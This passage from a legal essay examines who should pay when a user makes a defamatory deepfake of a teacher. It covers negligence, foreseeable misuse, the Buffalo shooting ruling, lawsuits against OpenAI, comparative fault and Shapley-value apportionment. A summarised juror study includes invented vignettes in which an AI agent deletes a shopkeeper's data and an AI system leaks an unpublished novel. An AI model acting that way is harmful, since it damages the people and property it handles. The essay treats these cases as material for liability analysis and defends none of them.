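Finally, the developer is liable only if the missing check would have stopped this user, who might have found a way round it. Courts usually ask whether the check would more probably than not have worked, and don't reduce damages to reflect any remaining doubt. If the check had a 60 per cent chance of stopping this user, the developer is liable for the full $90,000 that the generator added to the loss. At 40 per cent it owes nothing, so a small change in the technical evidence can decide the whole claim.

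The teacher faces another obstacle, unrelated to the user, because negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. American and English courts are reluctant to award compensation for lost earnings alone. She would probably need to add other claims, such as defamation or a claim under a deepfake statute, which have their own rules about who counts as the wrongdoer.

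### Foreseeing misuse and foreseeing a particular user

A claim about how the developer designed its product does not depend on whether it had heard of this user or this teacher. The decorator could not have named the thief, and the borstal officers did not know which yacht the boys would damage. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver was allegedly travelling at more than 100 miles an hour while using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed, and hit another car. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a designer's duty of care covers reasonably foreseeable risks, which can include risks from deliberate misuse. Snapchat therefore did not need to know which users would speed if it could foresee that some would. The court sent the question of legal cause back to the lower court.

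Knowledge about a particular person matters when the complaint is about a company's failure to suspend an account, call the police or warn a victim, rather than about a general design decision. American law normally imposes no duty to control a stranger. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976), after a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and later did so. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It relied on the relationship between therapist and patient, and no appellate court has yet decided whether a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with its users.

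A plaintiff can combine the two arguments. If a chatbot made a user more dangerous, for example by reinforcing a delusion, its developer is no longer a bystander and owes the ordinary duty to take care in its own conduct. Much of the litigation over chatbots is about whether the company created the danger or merely failed to stop it.

### The Buffalo ruling

The most important recent American decision on intervening crimes and online systems, *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), concerns algorithms that rank content. On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, an 18-year-old white supremacist, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives brought four lawsuits against social media companies, alleging that they had designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use and promote extreme content, and had helped to radicalise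 him. A trial judge refused to dismiss the claims in 2024, but a divided Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them on 25 July 2025, largely because of Section 230.

On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority relied on causation instead of Section 230. Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the crime was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of decisions about how to design and run the platforms. The majority called the shooter's actions "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law", which kept the question from a jury. It reached that conclusion while assuming that everything in the complaints was true.

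The opinion is unsigned and less than 1,000 words long. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, counts the vote as 3-1-3 because Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the majority but wrote separately. He speculates that the dissent was going to be the majority opinion until she changed sides. He also thinks the majority added a footnote to win her vote. The footnote limits the ruling to the unusual facts of the case, in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly.

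Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products, and she had "little doubt" that a suitable plaintiff could link such design to harm to young users' mental health. But she objected to the further step from an addicted user to a massacre. She noted how carefully Gendron had planned the attack, and wrote that she knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content legally caused a violent crime. She warned that liability would be very broad if a correlation between social media use and some kind of crime were enough. She also thought the claims depended partly on the racist content itself, which brought them close to the kind of claim that Section 230 bars.

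Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who thought the families had alleged enough for their case to continue. She argued that a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice that defective products, and a failure to warn about them, could lead to one. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the dissent also cited Gendron's diary, where he called himself an online "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded". The diary bears on whether his choice was as free as the majority's reasoning implies.

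The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, its streaming service Twitch, and the message board 4chan on a separate ground, that Section 230 protected them. The plaintiffs argued that the protection did not apply because the services had addictive features, but the complaints never identified those features. The dissenters agreed about Twitch, Discord and 4chan, so the judges were much less divided here than on causation. The court based this ruling on the wording of the complaints and did not announce a general exemption for services without recommendation algorithms.

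The same court had applied the rule about foreseeable wrongs in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Teenagers working at a school took dangerous chemicals from a poorly secured laboratory and left them outside, where an eight-year-old found them and burned himself. The school was liable because the theft was "the foreseeable harm that shapes the duty imposed". The two decisions are easier to reconcile if one considers what each defendant's precautions were meant to prevent. A school locks up chemicals so that children will not take them and get hurt. A careful company avoids addictive design mainly to protect its users' sleep, schooling and mental health, and the murder of shoppers by one of those users is a very different kind of harm.

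But the majority's reason, that the crime was extraordinary, is more open to doubt. By 2022, gunmen steeped in online racism had already committed massacres in Christchurch and El Paso. Such attacks are extremely rare relative to the billions of people who use these platforms, but they are not surprising given what a company's own safety staff would have worried about. The dissenters had a good argument that jurors should choose between these views, as they usually do when reasonable people disagree about foreseeability.

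*Patterson* will help a generator's developer less than the headlines suggest. Gendron's victims had to argue that platforms changed a person, who then chose to kill with a gun. The teacher alleges that the product made the thing that injured her. A company that runs a video generator also routinely receives requests for damaging clips, whereas a massacre is not an ordinary event for a social media company. The ruling is more useful to companies whose chatbots allegedly encouraged violence, although it binds only New York's courts.

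### The suits against OpenAI

The widow's suit against OpenAI concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded others. According to news reports on his chat logs, he had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how the country would react to a shooting there. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

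OpenAI's defence to the widow's suit is that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. This is a strong reply to the claim that it should have called the police, but a weaker one to the claim that it should have designed ChatGPT to recognise a run of questions about weapons, crowds and publicity, since a designer needs to foresee only that some users will plan attacks. The company has also said publicly that ChatGPT's answers contained widely available information. If so, the gunman could probably have found the same facts with a search engine, and the widow would have trouble showing that ChatGPT made any difference. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her reply to another defence, that the First Amendment protects the company's conduct.

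OpenAI knew much more about the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent conversations. Employees had discussed telling the Canadian police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a report, which was a credible and imminent plan. Victims' families have sued. OpenAI had warning about this user, so its defence has to be that the threshold was reasonable and that it applied it properly.

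The families may find it harder to show that a report would have changed anything. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack. The police had already visited the home over concerns about the shooter's mental health, and had at one point taken away guns that were later returned. Officers had been willing to act, but their earlier intervention did not prevent the attack.

In the suit closest to the teacher's case, a woman sued OpenAI in California in April 2026 over a former partner who had stalked her. She alleges that months of conversations with ChatGPT had strengthened his delusions, and that he used it to write false psychological reports about her in clinical language, which he sent to her family, friends and employer. According to her complaint, an automated system had flagged his account over mass-casualty weapons and shut it down, but an employee restored it the next day. She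 later reported the abuse to OpenAI.

He spread the reports himself, without any ranker, so her case resembles the table's row with only a user and a generator. That makes it a clearer test of a generator's responsibility than the teacher's case. The reports harmed her because they looked professional, and without help he would probably have written something an employer could more easily dismiss. If her account is right, OpenAI also had notice, first from its own system and then from her. Littlewoods escaped liability partly because nobody had told it about the earlier fires, and OpenAI would not have that defence.

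Whether he was delusional matters less under this rule than under the sole-cause view, because it was foreseeable that someone, delusional or not, would use a system that writes convincing clinical prose to defame a former partner. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on causation in any of these suits.

### Does the rule catch every general tool?

The main objection to this view is that some misuse of any general tool is foreseeable. People write blackmail letters in word processors and plan burglaries with online maps. If foreseeability were enough for liability, the makers of these tools would have to compensate the victims of their customers' crimes, and they would respond by raising prices, refusing harmless requests or leaving the market. Halligan's worry about liability that "would sweep broadly" is a version of this objection.

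The reply is that foreseeable misuse is not enough to make a developer responsible. The developer must also have failed to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable care depends on the precautions available. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Since few precautions work every time, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

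Suppose that people make ten million clips a year with a video generator, that 100 of them do the kind of damage the teacher suffered, and that the generator adds $90,000 to the loss each time, for a total of $9 million. A filter that stops two thirds of the damaging clips would prevent $6 million of that loss. The filter costs $1 million a year to run and wrongly refuses 100,000 harmless requests, each worth $20 to the person who made it, so its total cost is $3 million. Because the filter would prevent more loss than it costs, leaving it out is careless. If only ten clips a year did such damage, the filter would prevent $600,000 of loss at the same $3 million cost, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

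The ratio of harmful to ordinary use therefore affects the result but doesn't settle it. In the first version, only one clip in 100,000 was harmful, and the filter was still worth having. The word processor's maker avoids responsibility because no feasible filter could tell a blackmail letter from a scene in a novel without reading everybody's documents and often getting it wrong.

A weakness of this arithmetic is that it lets the convenience of many users outweigh the ruin of a few people who get nothing from the product. Some philosophers would say the teacher has a claim not to be put at serious risk for other people's entertainment, even if that entertainment is worth more in total. A court can account for this by giving severe harms more weight than their money value suggests. But a rule that ignored the refused requests altogether would push developers towards blocking satire, news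 reporting and films about real events.

Evidence about feasible safeguards is easier to get for generators than for most products, because several companies sell similar systems and outsiders can test them with the same prompts. The *Jane Doe* complaint against xAI relies on such comparisons when it lists what other developers do. A developer may still be liable if its competitors are equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand and his colleagues held a tug company liable for losing barges in a storm that its crews would have heard about on a working radio, although few tugs carried reliable sets at the time.

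Notice changes what reasonable care requires. A developer that has heard nothing about an account needs only sensible general protections. Once a victim sends evidence that a named user is making fakes of her, the same formula requires more, because checking that one account takes little effort and further harm is likely. This gives developers an incentive to know as little as possible, which courts usually address by asking what the company should have known as well as what it knew. The opposite danger is that developers will read far more private conversations than anyone wants, to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. OpenAI's choice of an imminent and credible threat as its threshold for calling the police was partly a decision about privacy, and a jury that considers only the Tumbler Ridge account will not see that side of it.

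If the developer has a good filter and responds to reports, but the user still gets past the filter, the teacher has no negligence claim against the developer. She would have to recover from the user, or from the platform if it was careless.

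## The view that each contributor should pay a share

A developer that failed to guard against foreseeable misuse shares liability with the user, and a platform that ignored the teacher's reports may share it too. A court must then decide how much of the $100,000 each one owes. Under several liability, also called proportional liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury assigns 80 per cent of the fault to the user and 10 per cent to each company, the teacher can collect $80,000 from the user and $10,000 from each company. She cannot collect the user's $80,000 from the companies, even if the user has no money.

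### How courts set the shares

When harm comes in separate parts, courts divide it by cause. If two farmers let their dogs run loose, and one dog kills four sheep while the other kills six, each farmer pays for the sheep his own dog killed, regardless of which farmer was more careless. Courts can't divide an indivisible harm this way. When two careless drivers collide and kill a pedestrian, neither caused a particular part of the death, so the jury compares their conduct and assigns each a percentage of the responsibility. Lawyers call this comparative fault.

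The *Restatement (Third)* combines the two methods in its volume on apportionment. A court first divides the harm by cause as far as the evidence allows, and then divides each part that several people caused according to each person's responsibility for it.

Using the invented figures in the teacher's case, the user pays the $5,000 of loss that required nobody else. If fault is split 80, 10 and 10 per cent between the user, developer and platform, the developer owes a ninth of the $15,000 that required only the user and the generator, and a tenth of the $75,000 that required all three, or about $9,170. The same method gives about $8,060 for the platform and $82,770 for the user. Each company pays a little less than 10 per cent because neither caused the whole loss. A real court would seldom have such figures, and would probably treat the loss as indivisible.

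Much of this law is recent. In California until 1975, a victim who had been even slightly careless could recover nothing from a careless defendant. The state's supreme court then replaced that rule with comparative fault, but three years later it confirmed that each careless defendant still owed the victim the whole of an indivisible loss. Voters partly reversed this in 1986 by adopting Proposition 51, which included section 1431.2 of the Civil Code. That section makes liability for non-economic damages "several only". Such damages include pain, humiliation and injury to reputation, but not lost wages. The section applies only to claims for personal injury, property damage and wrongful death, so it might not cover the teacher's claim. If it did, she could recover only a share from each careless company for her humiliation, but either company might still owe all of her lost salary.

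### The case for shares

The moral argument for several liability is that nobody should pay for another person's wrong. A developer with a poor filter is at fault for the filter, but it did not choose the teacher as a target or post the clip. If a jury assigns it a tenth of the fault and it has to pay more than a tenth of the damages, it is paying for the user's malice. Proposition 51 included a finding that plaintiffs were suing "deep pocket" defendants for their money or insurance, with little or no basis for finding them at fault. A large AI company is an obvious target for that kind of lawsuit.

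Some division is also needed for the sums to come out right, because the three "but for" losses add up to $270,000.

Supporters add that shares give each company the right incentives. A developer that pays for its own contribution has a reason to improve its filter, but no reason to refuse harmless requests out of fear of a ranker it can't control. Shares can also correct a weakness in the ordinary "but for" test of causation. If two factories each release enough poison to kill every fish in a river, neither is a "but for" cause, because the other would have killed the fish anyway. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers*, found that under a strict "but for" rule each injurer may be careless because it expects the other to be. Dividing the loss by a formula called the Shapley value, explained below, removes the problem.

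However, the incentive argument is weaker when one contributor is malicious. If both companies in a chain are careless and one improves, the other's share grows, so each has a reason to improve. But a deliberate user will always take most of the fault, however the companies behave. For the generator with 100 damaging clips a year, a filter costs $1 million to run and refuses harmless requests worth another $2 million. If the developer pays 10 per cent of each $100,000 loss, it owes $1 million a year without the filter, even if every victim sues. That is no more than the filter's running costs, although the filter would have prevented $6 million of harm. The developer also keeps the customers whom the filter would have annoyed.

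### Weighing malice against carelessness

Courts faced this problem long before generative AI. In October 1988 an intruder came through the bedroom window of Christi Veazey's apartment in Metairie, Louisiana, and raped her. Nobody ever identified him. She sued Southmark, the company that managed the complex. The complex had inadequate window locks and poor lighting, and the company had misled her about its security. Southmark asked the judge to let the jury assign part of the fault to the rapist, but the judge refused. The jury set her damages at $180,000, and the judge ordered Southmark to pay all of it.

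In *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation Associates, Ltd* (1994), the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld that judgment over three dissents. The majority accepted that Louisiana law allowed juries to compare deliberate and careless fault, but left trial judges to decide in each case whether they should. It ruled out the comparison in this case because Southmark's duty was to protect its tenants from this very kind of attack. It also expected any rational juror to give the rapist "the lion's share" of the fault, which would leave landlords with less reason to fix their locks. It thought deliberate wrongdoing differs from carelessness in kind, so a true comparison is often impossible.

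Justice Watson, who joined the majority, added that a rapist is 100 per cent at fault. This is a strange way to support a judgment that made Southmark pay 100 per cent of the damages. It makes sense only if two parties can each be wholly at fault for the same harm, in which case there is no single total of fault to divide between them.

Justice Hall, dissenting, thought that malice and carelessness differ only in degree. Louisiana juries already compared carelessness with strict liability, where the defendant may have done nothing wrong, and he thought that was harder than comparing carelessness with malice. He also thought it odd that Southmark should owe more because the other wrongdoer had acted deliberately. If a second careless company had been involved instead, Southmark could have shared the loss with it. Under the statute then in force, he would have limited Southmark's liability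 to half the damages, or $90,000.

Legal opinion was also divided. White's *Comparative Responsibility Sometimes* defended the majority's case-by-case method against a blanket rule either way. But Louisiana has since moved towards Hall's view. The current article 2323 of its Civil Code, published by the Louisiana Legislature, applies comparative fault "regardless of the basis of liability", except that a victim's own carelessness does not reduce her claim against someone who harmed her on purpose. A 2014 appeal ruling, available on Justia, describes how another Louisiana court had by 1999 approved a jury's decision to give a deliberate wrongdoer a share.

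The deliberate wrongdoer's share can be very large. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), a former motel employee had murdered a guest, and the jury put 97 per cent of the fault on the killer and 2 per cent on the motel's owner, who therefore owed $41,400 of a $2.07 million loss. The guest's estate argued that a criminal should get no share of the fault when the owner's "very duty" was to protect guests from crime. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected that argument because of the wording of the state's Comparative Fault Act. The wider dispute over comparing deliberate and careless wrongs continues in Indiana. Case Clips (2026), a digest of the state's court decisions, reports a recent trespass case in which an appeal court called deliberate wrongs "qualitatively different" from careless ones.

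California treats careless and deliberate defendants differently. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked by a stranger in a bar's parking lot sued the bar over its poor lighting and lack of security. The facts are close to Veazey's, but the appeal court reached the opposite result and let the bar reduce its non-economic damages by the attacker's share. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a deliberate wrongdoer could not do the same. Darren Burley had died after sheriff's deputies pinned him face down on the ground. A jury found that one of them, David Aviles, had used unreasonable force and was responsible for 20 per cent of the death. It held the other deputies together responsible for 40 per cent and Burley himself for the remaining 40 per cent. The court ruled that Aviles owed all $8 million of the non-economic damages, not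 the $1.6 million that matched his share.

In California, a person who meant the harm owes all the damages, while a careless person owes only a share of the non-economic damages. For the teacher's humiliation, the user would be liable for the full amount and each company for perhaps a tenth. This is fair between the companies and the user, because malice is no excuse for paying less, but it is harder to justify to the teacher. The developer's duty to check prompts, like Southmark's duty to fit proper locks, exists because some people mean harm. The duty loses most of its value if the developer owes less because the user was malicious. The *Veazey* majority had the stronger argument, although its claim that nobody can compare the two kinds of fault is doubtful, since juries in several states now do so.

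The objection is much weaker when fault is divided between the developer and the platform. If both were careless, a jury can compare the developer's missing filter with the platform's failure to act on a report, much as it compares the fault of two bad drivers.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has passed a rule for dividing fault between two companies that handle the same AI system. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's earlier AI act in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, home sales and leases, loans, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores job applicants, and the tool discriminates against older people. If applicants sue under the state's discrimination laws, the court must decide how much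 of the fault belongs to the tool's developer and how much to the employer, which the act calls the deployer. The act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law already allows.

The act also makes a developer liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This is narrower than the common-law rule on foreseeable misuse. If an employer uses a shift-scheduling tool to choose whom to dismiss, the developer is not liable under the act, even if it could easily have predicted that some employers would do so. The act generally voids any clause that makes a developer or deployer cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory conduct, so that companies cannot undo the division of liability by contract. This would not have stopped xAI from relying on its indemnity clause against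 Harwood, because Harwood was a user, not a deployer.

Neither system in the teacher's case falls under the act. The act's definition of a consequential decision leaves out content moderation, search and product recommendations. It also leaves out systems that generate content in conversation with consumers, if nobody markets them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way. The act divides fault only between developers and deployers, so its drafters didn't have to decide how much should go to a malicious stranger. It is therefore a useful precedent for the teacher's two companies but not for the user.

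### A formula for dividing by cause

Fault percentages are judgements, and two juries can reach very different ones on the same evidence, so some economists have looked for a rule based on causes. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves together. In this method, contributors join one at a time, and each is charged for the harm its arrival adds. Because that amount depends on who joins first, each contributor's share is the average over every possible order.

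For the formula, let v(S) be the loss that would occur if only the members of a group S took part, and let n be the number of contributors. Contributor i then pays the sum, over every group S that does not include i, of

[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of members in S and "!" means the product of all whole numbers up to that number. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The second is the harm that i then adds. With three contributors there are six orders.

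| Order of joining | User adds | Generator adds | Ranker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, generator, ranker | $5,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 |
| User, ranker, generator | $5,000 | $90,000 | $5,000 |
| Generator, user, ranker | $20,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Generator, ranker, user | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Ranker, user, generator | $10,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Ranker, generator, user | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$40,000** | **$32,500** | **$27,500** |

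The user therefore pays 40 per cent, the developer 32.5 per cent and the platform 27.5 per cent. These orders are used only to calculate an average, so it doesn't matter that the developer acted first.

Splitting each part of the loss equally among the contributors required to cause it gives the same answer. The user pays all of the first $5,000, half of the $15,000 that also required the generator, half of the $5,000 that also required the ranker, and a third of the remaining $75,000, which required all three, for a total of $40,000.

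Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole amount, contributors who add the same harm in every combination pay the same, a contributor who never adds anything pays nothing, and dividing two separate losses separately gives the same totals as dividing them together. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) argue that these conditions fit the basic principles of tort law. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply the rule to cases in which there was more than enough to cause the harm, as with the two factories. Each factory adds the whole loss if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each pays half. In the same way, if the teacher's enemy had posted two equally damaging clips from two companies' generators, neither developer could avoid paying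 by blaming the other.

### What the formula leaves to judgement

The table of losses in the teacher's case assumes that, without the ranker, only the user's followers would have seen the clip. But a platform without a ranker might still show posts in time order and let people reshare them, and a convincing clip of a teacher committing a crime could spread a long way there. If the clip would have cost her $62,000 without the ranker instead of $20,000, and the other figures stayed the same, the ranker would add $38,000 to the loss the user and generator cause together, not $80,000.

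| | User | Developer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ranker, only followers see the clip | 40% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Without the ranker, the clip spreads through a feed in time order | 47% | 39.5% | 13.5% |

The platform's bill falls from $27,500 to $13,500, and the developer and the user each owe $7,000 more. Nobody has acted differently, and the teacher has lost the same amount. The shares change only because we imagine a different alternative to the ranker. Researchers can try to measure what a ranker adds, but they first have to choose what to compare it with.

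The developer can make the same argument. If the user could have got an equally convincing clip from another company, this generator adds no harm whatever order the contributors are added in, so its share is zero, and the user pays 60 per cent and the platform 40 per cent. Every defendant will therefore argue that nearly as much harm would have happened without it. The Shapley shares depend heavily on which alternative is used for comparison, and the formula doesn't specify one. Negligence law helps a little by comparing each defendant with a careful one, since a careful platform may well have a ranker, but each company would then dispute what proper care required.

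The formula doesn't depend on intent either. Suppose the user had made the clip as a joke for a few friends who knew it was fake, and one of them had posted it by mistake. The losses could be the same, and the user's side of the chain would still owe 40 per cent. That seems far too little for the real user, who wanted to ruin a stranger.

Economists can correct for this by giving each contributor a weight and splitting each part of the loss in proportion to the weights instead of equally. If the weights are the jury's 80, 10 and 10, the user pays about $82,770, the developer $9,170 and the platform $8,060. The Restatement's method gave the same sums because, as *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows, the weighted formula corresponds to the legal method of dividing by cause and then by responsibility.

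Someone still has to choose the weights. Dehez and Ferey also describe the acceptable divisions, meaning those that no group of wrongdoers could object to. In the teacher's case, a contributor could reasonably object to paying more than its presence added to the loss. That limits the platform to $80,000 and the developer to $90,000, and requires the user to pay at least $5,000. Almost any division that a jury might choose passes this test. Dehez and Ferey show that every acceptable division corresponds to some set of weights, so one can calculate the weights a verdict implies, but not whether they are the right ones.

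### How jurors divide the fault

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people set such percentages when a generative AI system is involved. They asked 199 American adults to act as jurors and gave each two of four invented stories in which someone lost $100,000. In one story, a fan clones an influencer's voice, makes recordings in which she claims to have been kidnapped, and shares them with other fans. A scammer uses one to trick her husband into paying a ransom. In another, a man with a kidney condition is injured by fasting after a friend passes on an AI diet plan along with his own advice. In the other two, an AI system reveals parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded, and an AI agent deletes a shopkeeper's data from a shared server.

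The jurors divided the fault three times. The first time, they could assign it to the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system, or the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. The third time, the jurors learned how their percentages would turn into money, and an on-screen calculator showed what each party would owe.

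In the first phase, 36 per cent of jurors gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. They blamed it much more often in the stories where the company had contributed to the harm. Jurors gave the system a share in about 40 per cent of answers on the leaked novel and 37 per cent on the deleted data, but in 16 per cent on the kidnapping and 10 per cent on the diet.

Where that share went in the second phase, when jurors could no longer blame the AI system, depends on how one measures it. One juror had given the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the system 15. If the company should answer for its own system, its share should rise to 55. By this standard, 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the system moved some of that blame to the victim or the user. But a juror might drop the system and scale up the other shares, which gives the victim about 12 per cent,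 the company 47 and the user 41. Only 27 per cent of answers shifted more blame to the victim or user than this scaling would. Another juror with the same starting figures ended at 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, so the company's share fell once its software could not be blamed. The 73 per cent figure assumes that the company is responsible for its software's fault, which is the point in dispute. The 27 per cent figure is firmer evidence that some people blame the victim or user when they can't blame a machine.

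The shares given to each party varied widely by story. The researchers wrote the kidnapping story to suggest about 80 per cent for the fan, 20 per cent for the couple and nothing for the company, because the fan had also made recordings with ordinary software and nobody could show that the scammer had used one made with AI. The average answers were close to this. They were also close to the intended split for the leaked novel, which was 45 per cent each for the company and the editor and 10 per cent for the author. In the other two stories, respondents gave the victims much of the fault, with an average of 64 per cent for the man who fasted and 41 per cent for the shopkeeper. The company's share therefore seems to depend heavily on whether its product clearly did the damage, which would help the teacher's claim against the developer.

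These results can't show how jurors would treat the teacher's enemy, because the only deliberate wrongdoer in the four stories, the scammer, was not among those the participants could blame. Like the jury in Veazey's case, they divided the loss as though the criminal had no share in it. If they could also have blamed a malicious user, the companies' shares would probably have been much smaller.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt percentage shares of fault in general. The researchers asked jurors whether each party had contributed to the harm, had meant it, should have prevented it and could have done so. When these answers made one party look worse than another, jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. But when a juror's answers were the same for two parties, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. Jurors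 are fairly consistent about which party is more at fault but much less consistent about how much more, and under several liability what the victim gets depends on the exact shares.

In the third phase, some jurors learned that a company's liability would jump, or a victim's compensation vanish, if a percentage crossed a certain line. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had learned only about rules without such jumps. One juror raised the company's share in the leaked novel from 10 per cent to 51, exactly enough to make it liable for everything, and explained the change by assuming something about the company's promises that was not in the story. Because such cases were rare, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely make careless AI companies and users each liable for the whole of an indivisible loss. Their main reason is that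 users, to whom much of the blame moved, usually have less money than the companies.

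## The view that each contributor answers for the whole harm

Dividing the teacher's loss into shares compensates her fully only if everyone can pay. A user who harms a stranger out of spite may have no savings, and insurers rarely cover harm the policyholder intended. Under joint and several liability, the teacher may collect the whole sum from any one liable defendant, who may then seek repayment from the others. This shifts the risk that one defendant can't pay from the teacher to the other defendants.

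### One harm and several debtors

Courts have long applied this rule to people who commit a wrong together. UBC Wiki's *Torts/Apportionment of liability* describes a Canadian libel case, *Hill v. Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that someone who writes a libel and someone who repeats it each owe all the damages. In the teacher's case, the user made the libel and the platform repeated it to 100,000 people. But a platform that doesn't know what allegations a clip contains usually has defences that a deliberate repeater lacks, and in the United States Section 230 would probably protect it anyway.

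The rule also covers people who never acted together, if their separate carelessness produced an indivisible harm. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager who had lost the use of his legs in a race for novices sued the organisers. The association argued that his parents had carelessly let him ride and that it should owe only its own share. California's Supreme Court disagreed, because percentages of fault reflect how badly people behaved, not how much of the injury each caused. The court did allow the association to claim part of the money from the parents.

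The same reasoning applies to the $75,000 of the teacher's loss that required the user, the generator and the ranker together. If a court had the invented figures and the user was insolvent, the teacher could collect $95,000 from the two companies and would lose only the $5,000 that the user could have caused alone. The examples below treat the $100,000 as indivisible, as a real court probably would.

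Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that some AI systems also make the contributions impossible to separate. A research agent may choose its own sources and change direction as its user responds, so nobody can trace a given part of the result to the person or the software. They propose replacing the search for causes with strict or no-fault compensation schemes for businesses. They acknowledge that the roles are clear with an ordinary image generator, where the user writes the request and the system makes the picture. The teacher's loss is instead indivisible because one audience saw one clip and one school dismissed her.

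The teacher can collect her loss only once, however many defendants owe it. A defendant that pays more than its share may claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution. Under an older rule called indemnity, a careless defendant could usually recover everything from a deliberate wrongdoer. The *Restatement (Third)* allows the careless defendant only contribution. If the first set of shares applies, with 40 per cent for the user, 32.5 for the developer and 27.5 for the platform, a developer that paid the teacher $100,000 could claim $40,000 from the user and $27,500 from the platform.

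Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, objects that the *Restatement* also lets a deliberate wrongdoer who has paid the victim claim contribution from the careless defendants. A malicious user with enough money to pay the teacher could then demand $60,000 from the two companies. The old rule seems better here, because the user chose to cause the harm, while the companies only failed to prevent it.

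### When the user has no money

| If the user pays nothing | Developer pays | Platform pays | Teacher goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 40, 32.5 and 27.5, several liability | $32,500 | $27,500 | $40,000 |
| Same shares, joint liability | $54,167 | $45,833 | $0 |
| Shares of 80, 10 and 10, several liability | $10,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Same shares, joint liability | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

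Under several liability and the first set of shares, the teacher recovers $60,000. Under the joint rule, she can recover $100,000 from either company. The table shows what each company pays after they settle with each other and divide the user's $40,000 in proportion to their own shares. The developer pays 32.5 ÷ 60 of the loss, or about $54,167, and the platform pays 27.5 ÷ 60, or about $45,833.

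If the jury assigns the likelier shares of 80, 10 and 10, the difference is much larger, because the teacher recovers only $20,000 under several liability. Harris (2020), in *The Allocation of Fault Between Intentional and Negligent Tortfeasors*, describes a perverse result for hotels that ignore human trafficking on their premises. The worse the trafficker's conduct, the less the hotel pays, even though worse conduct gives the hotel a stronger reason to act.

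The joint rule can also leave one company liable for the whole harm. If Section 230 protects the platform, the platform owes the teacher nothing and the developer has no claim against it. A careless developer would then owe the full $100,000 for a clip that would have cost the teacher only $20,000 without the ranker. A judge who could separate the causes would reduce that only to $90,000. American generator companies have reason to dislike this combination of rules, but the unfairness comes from Section 230, and cutting the teacher's compensation would not remove it.

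Some legislatures prefer a compromise called reallocation. The court assigns each defendant a share of the damages, and if the victim shows that she cannot collect one share, the court divides it among the other defendants. The Uniform Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act, a 2002 model law for the states, does this but makes a victim who was also careless bear part of the uncollected share. The teacher did nothing wrong, so she would receive the same $100,000 but have to collect it from two companies instead of one.

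### The rule for failing to prevent a deliberate wrong

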